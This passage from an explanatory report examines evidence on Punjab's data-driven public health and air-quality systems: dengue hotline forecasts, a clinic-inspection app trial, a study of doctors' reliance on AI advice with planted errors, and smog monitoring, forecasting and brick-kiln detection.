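Another weakness is that the model had no example of the kind of outbreak officials most wanted to prevent, because neither 2012 nor 2013 had a large epidemic. *Breteau index as a potential warning tool for dengue outbreaks* (Afzal, Mukhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 confirmed cases in Lahore in 2012 and 1,316 in 2013, compared with 16,984 in 2011.

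### Whether the warnings reduced dengue

PITB put the forecasts on a dashboard for health officials, who could send field workers to the towns most at risk. According to SciDev.Net's *Pakistan predicts dengue cases with helpline data* (2016), Ben Althouse, a disease modeller at the Santa Fe Institute in the United States, considered this the main value of the project because most forecasting studies never give officials a way to see the predictions.

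Abdur Rehman and colleagues say they observed the hotline system's "direct impact", and report that confirmed cases in Lahore fell from 21,000 in 2011 to 257 in 2012. The 21,000 appears to be the total for the whole province, but cases fell sharply by any count. The forecasts can hardly have caused the fall, since the model's data began only in January 2012. The hotline, the spraying and immunity among people who had caught the virus in 2011 could all have contributed. Lakshminarayanan Subramanian, a co-author, told IEEE Spectrum that the team was still working to verify the effect scientifically.

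A later study, co-authored by Saif, tested the spraying rather than the forecasts. *Quantifying the localized relationship between vector containment activities and dengue incidence* (Abdur Rehman, Salje and colleagues, 2020) used records of 3.9 million anti-mosquito activities in Lahore and Rawalpindi, which health workers had photographed and geotagged with PITB's phone app. The researchers matched each dengue patient whose immediate surroundings had received one type of treatment in the previous 30 days with another who fell ill nearby at about the same time, but whose surroundings had received none. New cases within 50 metres were 10% less likely after indoor spraying (95% confidence interval 1–19%) and 20% less likely after fogging (4–34%). Health workers chose where to spray, so hidden differences between the places could explain some of the reduction. The study is still better evidence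 than the citywide fall in cases, because it compared patients from the same area during the same outbreak.

Dengue later returned to Lahore, with 19,942 confirmed cases in 2021, more than in 2011, and thousands in each of the next two years. Talib (2026), in *Lahore enjoying dengue ebb*, reported city government figures that include 118 deaths in 2021. Cases fell to 781 in 2025 and 23 in 2026 as of late September, though the dengue season was not over.

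PITB still runs the monitoring system. It had 77,000 registered phone users in October 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *Thousands help track dengue online* (2023), and PITB was training hospital staff to enter patient data in February 2026 (PITB, 2026). But the early warnings that Afzal and colleagues describe are based on mosquito larvae rather than telephone calls. Inspectors calculate the number of water containers with larvae per 100 houses, and a figure above 3 triggers an alert for the next one to four weeks. It is unclear whether anyone still produces the hotline forecasts.

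Afzal and colleagues checked the larvae alerts in two small areas of Rawalpindi in 2024. The alerts preceded nearly all confirmed cases, but 12 of 32 were false alarms in one area and 27 of 51 in the other. The researchers picked both areas from places that had epidemics that year, so the share of false alarms is probably higher elsewhere. The 2020 study cites a review that found little evidence linking such larvae counts to dengue risk. The province may therefore have moved to a weaker warning signal, but nobody has compared the two methods over the same period.

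### Smartphones for clinic inspectors

A randomised trial gave another of Punjab's data systems a much stronger test. The system did not use AI, but the trial examined whether officials act on the data they receive, which also matters for the camera network. Inspectors were supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month, but before the trial fewer than a quarter of clinics had received their latest monthly visit. Doctors were often absent too.

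The province responded with a phone app called Monitoring the Monitors. Zubair Bhatti, a former civil servant, developed the programme, and Asim Fayaz, a LUMS computer science graduate, implemented it, according to the International Growth Centre's *Monitoring the Monitors*. Inspectors used it to record staff attendance, medicines and patient numbers. The app added the time and location, and inspectors had to photograph themselves with every employee they marked as present. The results went straight to a dashboard for senior health officials.

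Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, including Ali Hasanain of LUMS, tested the app in 35 of Punjab's 36 districts (*Data and Policy Decisions*, 2020). They randomly chose 18 districts to receive it, while the other 17 kept using paper forms. Survey workers made unannounced visits to 850 clinics, once before the app was introduced and twice afterwards.

In June 2012, 51.9% of clinics in the app districts had received an inspection in the previous month, compared with 25.5% in the other districts. By October the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%. The gap had shrunk from 26 percentage points to 10, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. Inspectors may have worked harder while the app was new, then learned that a missed visit had few consequences.

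The trial found no reliable improvement in doctors' attendance. By chance, attendance before the trial was much higher in the app districts, at 41% compared with 24% in the other districts. One analysis, which adjusted for each clinic's earlier attendance, suggested that the app raised doctors' attendance by 10 percentage points. Another, which compared the change over time in the two groups of districts, found a fall of 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The second estimate is probably more reliable because its method removes the initial gap more completely.

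The researchers also hid a second experiment in the dashboard, which marked a clinic in red if an inspector found three or more of its seven staff absent. Officials did not know the rule. Clinics with two absences and clinics with three should be similar, so a later difference between them would suggest that the red mark had prompted officials to act. Doctors were present at 41.3% of the marked clinics on a later visit, compared with 23.6% of the unmarked ones. Government staff told the researchers that senior officials had probably reprimanded the doctors.

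This result is promising but fragile, because it depends on only 130 inspection reports from 112 clinics. The researchers counted red marks made 11 to 25 days before a survey visit, a period they chose after examining 750 possible ones. The effect appeared in many of those periods, but it lost statistical significance when they included clinics further from the cutoff. The effect also seemed to depend on politics. A red mark raised attendance by 36 points in the most competitive third of constituencies and had no apparent effect in the least competitive third. In interviews, 44% of senior health officials said a politician had interfered with their attempts to discipline an employee during the previous year.

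The app cost $17,800 to set up and $510 a month to run, so even a modest benefit could have justified it. The province extended it to all districts in 2014 with PITB's help, according to *Health Watch*, a publication of PSPU, a unit of Punjab's health department. That December, the province also introduced a separate system, with 180 newly hired monitors who visited clinics in pairs. PITB's *Ensuring Health Service Standards Through MEA Health* describes the monitors as retired army officers and claims that clinics "tremendously improved", but does not compare these clinics with ones the monitors did not visit. Callen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the original system was still operating, but its current status is unclear.

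### Doctors and a chatbot's planted errors

More recently, researchers at LUMS have studied how people use AI advice. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist, and Ayesha Ali, an economist, led a trial that tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still follow its advice when it was wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

The trial ran from 20 June to 15 August and enrolled 44 doctors, according to DecenTrialz's copy of its registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The doctors came from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and each had completed at least 10 hours of training in using a language model, including how to judge its answers. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, along with their usual reference material. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors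 in the recommendations for three cases. The other half saw recommendations without planted errors. Under the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Doctors who saw the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in medicine. They were also 18.3 percentage points less likely to put the correct diagnosis first. The reported effect on the overall score is 14 points, although the averages differ by only 11.6, probably because the 14-point figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between doctors or cases.

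If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases would be about twice as large, between 23 and 28 points. That would be a serious effect for doctors who had been trained to check the model's answers and were free to ignore them. With only 44 doctors, the exact size is uncertain.

Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the loss as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the registered comparison group also had AI advice. The trial report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, states that the comparison was with error-free AI advice. Doctors in the comparison group could score well by copying correct recommendations, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice. A third group without AI would have shown whether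 doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the trial cannot show how often ChatGPT-4o makes such mistakes or whether doctors would catch the ones it makes on its own. Qazi's team has also studied how doctors question a language model, and is running another trial of a prompt meant to help doctors judge when to trust AI. LUMS also reports a randomised trial, published in Nature Health, of whether AI tools help doctors in Pakistan diagnose more accurately.

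Like the doctors in the trial, police officers who check face matches must decide whether to accept a computer's suggestion. The trial is a reason to test officers before relying on human review as a safeguard, although it cannot show how often they would accept a wrong match.

### Links with the Safe City

There is little evidence that either university helped to develop the camera system. LUMS lists the "Punjab Safe City Authority" as a partner of its urban research centre, but does not name a joint project. The same list includes the ambulance and rescue service, the city's waste company, a mobile phone operator and several delivery firms. Any work with the authority could therefore have been about traffic or emergency response as easily as surveillance.

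ITU's connection was through Saif, whom the university credited in 2015 with a crime reporting system and an electronic traffic-fine system, among other projects. He also chaired PITB, which built software for the police, so the credit does not show that ITU's researchers worked on either system.

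## Measuring, forecasting and policing smog with AI

Lahore's air is worst in winter. Vehicles, factories and brick kilns pollute it all year, and in autumn farmers on both sides of the Indian border burn crop stubble. In summer the sun heats the ground, warm air rises and the pollution disperses. On winter nights the ground cools faster than the air above it, leaving a layer of warm air over the cold air near the ground. This temperature inversion traps smoke, which can build up for days when there is little wind.

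The usual measure of harmful smog is PM2.5, the mass of particles under 2.5 micrometres across in a cubic metre of air. Lahore's PM2.5 averaged 100.5 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) between 2 and 31 October 2026, according to figures from the Pakistan Air Quality Initiative (PAQI), a non-profit group, reported in *A breath of toxic air* (Mehmood, 2026). The World Health Organization's guideline is 15 for a single day and 5 for a yearly average. *Spatio-temporal variation analysis of PM2.5 in Lahore* (Shahbaz, Nizami and colleagues, 2026) found a mean of 125.5 between 2019 and 2025, 25 times the yearly guideline. Winter days often exceeded 300.

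Officials and newspapers mostly quote the Air Quality Index (AQI), which converts pollutant concentrations into a single score. Scores above 300 are hazardous on the American version.

### Whose readings to trust

The most reliable instruments are reference monitors. One common type, which Shahbaz and colleagues used, collects particles on a filter tape and measures how much beta radiation they absorb. Punjab's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Minute Mirror that one of its stations costs at least Rs15 million, while a private sensor costs about Rs20,000. The cheap sensors shine a laser through the air and estimate the mass of the particles from the light they scatter. Water droplets also scatter light, so these sensors can read too high in Lahore's winter fog.

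Calibration can correct much of this. Researchers put a cheap sensor beside a reference monitor for some weeks and fit a model such as

corrected PM2.5 = a + b × (sensor reading) + c × (humidity).

If the sensor shows 150 on damp days and 110 on dry days when the true value is 100, the fitted model subtracts more when the air is damp. Machine learning can replace the straight-line formula with a more flexible one. Shahbaz and colleagues developed such corrections for Lahore's low-cost sensors, but their conference abstract does not report how much error remained.

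Sensors in a network also need to give consistent readings. Saeed, Khaliq and colleagues (2024), in *Sustaining Low-Cost PM2.5 Monitoring Networks in South Asia*, ran a network with 61 sensors in Pakistan. They first put the sensors side by side and gave each a correction factor based on the group's median. A sensor that reads 20% above the median gets a factor of 1/1.2, or 0.83. This doesn't help if the median is wrong, and the correction can stop working over time. Dust in the fan and air chamber later made some sensors give readings of zero or impossibly high values until someone cleaned them.

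Satellites can help fill the gaps between monitors. In a LUMS project, Ahmad, Khalid and colleagues divided the Lahore area into 2,401 one-kilometre squares, only 30 of which had a monitor (*Spatiotemporal Air Quality Mapping in Urban Areas Using Sparse Sensor Data*, 2025). They estimated the AQI in the rest from the 30 monitors' readings, satellite measurements of haze, and data on weather, roads, population and green space. Their model was a graph neural network, which treats each square as a point linked to its neighbours and learns how conditions in one affect the others.

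To test the model, the researchers hid two monitors at a time and compared its estimates with the monitors' real readings. Over ten runs, the average error was 73 AQI points, or about 29%, which is enough to show "unhealthy" air as "very unhealthy" on the map. The error in ordinary use could be larger, because the data covered only 12 days in December 2024 and the researchers chose the model's settings based on results from the hidden monitors. They also did not compare the model with a simpler method, such as copying the reading of the nearest monitor.

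All of this depends on reliable reference readings, and people in Lahore have had reasons to doubt the official ones. LUMS's *Finding the blue skies* (2024) compared official data from 2019 to early 2022 with the US consulate's monitor. On 14 November 2020, an official station 4.6 kilometres from the consulate reported 63.7 µg/m³, while the consulate reported 452. The cheap sensors, a different kind of instrument, gave readings much closer to the consulate's than to the official ones, so the official stations were probably at fault. The province also used a more lenient index. LUMS counted one good day and 161 hazardous ones on the American scale, but the same data gave 89 good days and six severe ones on Punjab's scale.

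The EPA blamed the private sensors, saying that their owners had not calibrated them properly and that the devices had counted steam as pollution, which is plausible for this kind of device. ProPakistani reported that the private sensors averaged 331 and the official ones 239 in a two-day EPA comparison, but that difference does not show which set was wrong. The outlet also said the agency planned to act against people who published "fake" data. Sheraz Zaka, a Lahore lawyer, pointed out to Lok Sujag that the government had relied mainly on private data to declare smog a calamity while also calling that data illegal.

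Punjab has since bought many more monitors. Health Policy Watch's *Air pollution worsens globally* reports that the United States stopped publishing air readings from its embassies and consulates in March 2025, which removed one outside check on Punjab's data. That October, residents noticed that several Lahore stations had stopped updating on the official website, and some accused the environment department of switching them off when the air was worst. Dawn's *Punjab govt under fire for ‘manipulating’ air quality data* (2025) reports that the department denied this. Its secretary, Silwat Saeed, said the monitors had kept running, only the transmission of data had failed, and the missing readings were now online. Geo News' *AQI monitors in Lahore running without interruption, says Punjab govt* gives the delay as 12 hours, from 3am on 30 October to 3pm on 31 October, but those times are 36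 hours apart. Nobody has shown that officials hid anything. According to the University of Chicago, the Urban Unit, a planning organisation, has opened a network of 160 PM2.5 monitors in 14 Pakistani cities to the public. This network should make such disputes easier to settle.

### Forecasts and the guess they have to beat

A forecast of tomorrow's smog is useful only if it is better than assuming that tomorrow will be like today. Forecasters call this guess persistence, and it is hard to beat because smog often lasts for days. Take four invented days, following a day when PM2.5 was 180:

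| Day | Actual PM2.5 | Same as yesterday | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 190 | 180 | 170 |
| Wednesday | 200 | 190 | 220 |
| Thursday | 320 | 200 | 280 |
| Friday | 310 | 320 | 290 |

The model's average error is 25, compared with 37.5 for the persistence forecast, but its whole advantage comes from Thursday, when the smog suddenly thickened. On the other three days, the model is wrong by 20 and persistence by only 10. In a calm week the model would look useless, although schools and hospitals need the warning it gave on Thursday. A model's average error therefore means little without the error of persistence over the same days and a count of how many sudden rises the model caught.

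The test also has to cover more than one winter. Lahore's average AQI was 453 in November 2024 and 261 in November 2025. A model trained mainly on data from November 2024 would have had few examples of conditions like those in November 2025.

Resolution is another limit. *A Comparison of Lightweight Deep Learning Models for Particulate-Matter Nowcasting* (2025) tests models that predict particulate matter a few hours ahead across the Indian subcontinent, using estimates on a 0.4-degree grid from CAMS, the European Union's atmosphere monitoring service. At Lahore's latitude, each grid square is about 44 by 38 kilometres, almost the area of Lahore district. A model at this resolution might be able to warn the city as a whole, but it cannot show which neighbourhood has the worst air.

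Punjab launched its own forecasting system in late September 2025 and promised weekly public reports, according to The Express Tribune's *Smog battle to rely on air quality forecasts* (2025). Daily Times reported that the system used 41 monitoring stations at the time, and that the province planned to link it to European forecasting models and issue health advice for children, older people and those with lung disease. A week later, an EPA committee of officials and academics approved the model and its forecast for the next five days, but also asked the agency to compare its forecasts with others, according to Dawn's *EPA body okays new Air Quality Index forecasting model in Punjab* (2025). *Punjab launches AI-based system to tackle smog and improve air quality* (Mehmood, 2025) reports that Marriyum Aurangzeb, the senior provincial minister, then presented the system as AI that accurately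 predicts smog, including pollution drifting in from India.

None of these announcements includes an error figure, though producing one would take little work. In an early example from APP's *First smog early warning system reports improvement in Lahore’s air quality*, Lahore's AQI was 70 at 10am after overnight rain, and the system expected it to reach 92 by 2pm. If the EPA saved every such forecast with the reading that followed, anyone could calculate the error and compare it with that of a persistence forecast, which assumes the AQI will stay the same.

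Accounts differ on how fast the number of stations has grown. A column in The Kathmandu Post (2025) praising the government credited it with 75 stations and a seven-day AI forecast in November 2025. But The Express Tribune's *Real-time air quality dashboard launched* (2026) gives 59 stations in September 2026, up from three in 2024, with 100 planned. The higher figure may include other equipment. The new dashboard, which the EPA built with the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development, combines station data with satellite images, weather data and forecasts so inspectors can find pollution hotspots.

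### Kilns from above, exhaust from the roadside

Brick kilns are easier to find than most polluters because they are large, have a distinctive shape and stand in the open. LUMS researchers built one of the first programs to search for them across South Asia, originally to help end forced labour at kilns rather than to reduce smog. *Kiln-Net* (Nazir, Mian and colleagues, 2020) saves computing time by using a quick classifier to discard more than 99% of the satellite image patches. A slower detector then searches the rest for the exact position of any kilns.

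Two numbers matter for a search like this. Precision is the share of reported kilns that are real, and recall is the share of real kilns that the program reports. If an area has 100 kilns and the program reports 90, of which 81 are real, precision is 90% and recall is 81%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Kiln-Net had an average F1 score of 0.91 on 337,723 patches from 14 cities. If its precision and recall were similar, about nine in ten of its reports were right and it found about nine in ten kilns. Its accuracy of 99.96% is less informative because so few patches contained a kiln that a program that never reported one would have been 99.8% accurate. This estimate comes from combining the F1 score with the roughly 135 mistakes that the accuracy implies, which gives only about 750 patches with a kiln (assuming both figures describe the same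 patches and the mistakes were evenly split between false reports and missed kilns).

The later *Brick Kiln Dataset for Pakistan’s IGP Region Using AI* (2024) maps kilns across a larger area, Pakistan's part of the Indo-Gangetic Plain, which includes Lahore. A first search of satellite images found 20,000 candidates, and a check against sharper images confirmed about 11,000, a precision of roughly 55%. Recall may matter more to a regulator, since an inspector can dismiss a false candidate but will not visit a kiln that is missing from the map.

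The dataset also separates old fixed-chimney kilns from zigzag kilns, in which hot gas takes a winding path through the bricks and the fuel burns more cleanly. The government says more than 95% of Punjab's kilns have converted to the zigzag design. Repeating the satellite search would be a cheap way to check this claim, although an image shows only a kiln's design, not what fuel it burns.

Newer methods are not always better. Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, tested several in Lahore and four other cities. Their own model, which uses the surroundings and relative positions of sites, had a precision and recall of 0.79 across all five. A general image model called RemoteCLIP, with no special training on kilns beyond a small final adjustment, scored an F1 of 0.526 in Lahore. A set of fixed rules did as well, at 0.533. The rules look for the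 red of fired brick by calculating

(R − max(G, B)) / (R + max(G, B))

for each pixel, where R, G and B are its red, green and blue values, and then discard areas with many tall buildings. The paper lists a third method at 0.25, but this is the share of images in which the program drew a box around something, not an F1 score. The tests differed too much to rank the methods, but none of these results comes near Kiln-Net's 0.91.

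The Safe City cameras are supposed to do a similar job for vehicles, using software that identifies those emitting smoke. PSCA hasn't published the software's precision or recall. Cameras can detect thick black exhaust but not the fine particles from an engine that looks clean, and they detect least in dense smog, when the information would be most useful. In heavy traffic, the software could also attribute smoke to the wrong vehicle. The province says it has inspected the emissions of about 500,000 vehicles. If it recorded which of them the cameras had flagged and how many of those failed, it could calculate the software's precision from those inspections.

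### Whether the air got cleaner

The government says its measures, including data-driven enforcement, made the 2025–26 smog season much cleaner. Dawn's *Lahore’s air quality improves despite less rain, govt claims* (2026) gives the environment department's averages:

| Period | AQI a year earlier | AQI in 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 213 | 205 | −8 |
| November | 453 | 261 | −192 |
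| December | 235 | 247 | +12 |
| 1–10 January | 220 | 192 | −28 |

The department reported an average improvement of 58 points over these 102 days. November accounts for about 97% of that improvement when weighted by the number of days. The department also listed December as an improvement of 13 points, although the air got worse by its own averages.

The case for the government's measures rests largely on November 2025. PAQI's analysis, in Dawn's *Lahore sees significant reprieve from extreme smog* (2025), found that average PM2.5 fell by 37% that month to 181 µg/m³, and that the worst day's level fell from 539 to 237. The air still exceeded Pakistan's own limits every day. PAQI attributed the improvement mainly to wind and rain, which kept pollution from building up. The improvement vanished in December, which is hard to explain if better forecasts and enforcement had caused most of it.

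Sources give conflicting yearly figures for air pollution. In March 2026 officials celebrated a 33% fall in Punjab's PM2.5 in 2025, using data from IQAir, a Swiss company. Raza (2026), in *2025 remains cleanest year for air quality*, notes that the government had earlier called IQAir's data fake. IQAir also found that Pakistan's average fell by 8.7% that year, but Mehmood (2026) cites data from Smog Rank showing that the median across the country's cities rose by 29%. The two sources probably used different cities and sensors.

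The argument resumed this season when the chief minister called October 2026 the cleanest October in five years. PAQI measured 21% less PM2.5 than in October 2025, but its founder, Abid Omar, replied that wind speeds were about 35% higher. In the simplest model of a polluted city, the concentration is proportional to emissions divided by wind speed, so 35% more wind would cut pollution by 26% with no change in emissions, which is more than the fall PAQI measured. The model is crude, because wind can also carry smoke in from elsewhere, but it shows that the weather alone could explain the improvement.

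The department's best counterargument is that Lahore had half as much rain as in the previous October, which should have made the air dirtier. PAQI also reported that the mixing layer, the air near the ground in which pollution spreads out, had deepened by 25 metres, but the department says instruments in Lahore showed only 10. Either increase would matter a great deal if the layer were 50 metres deep, but very little if it were 500.

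Omar wants comprehensive emissions data, though he does not dismiss the government's work on factories, vehicles and crop fires. Researchers could also train a model on earlier years to predict the pollution that October's wind, rain and temperature would normally bring, then compare the prediction with the readings. They would need to use only monitors that ran in both years, since new stations in cleaner areas could lower the city's average even if pollution had not fallen.

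After the good spell, Lahore had 16 consecutive days of unhealthy air at the end of October, and on 1 November its AQI passed 400, the highest of any major city worldwide that day, according to Daily Pakistan's *Lahore again tops World's Most Polluted Cities* (2026). By 17 November, The Express Tribune's *Punjab steps up anti-smog operations* (2026) described the city's pollution as moderate.
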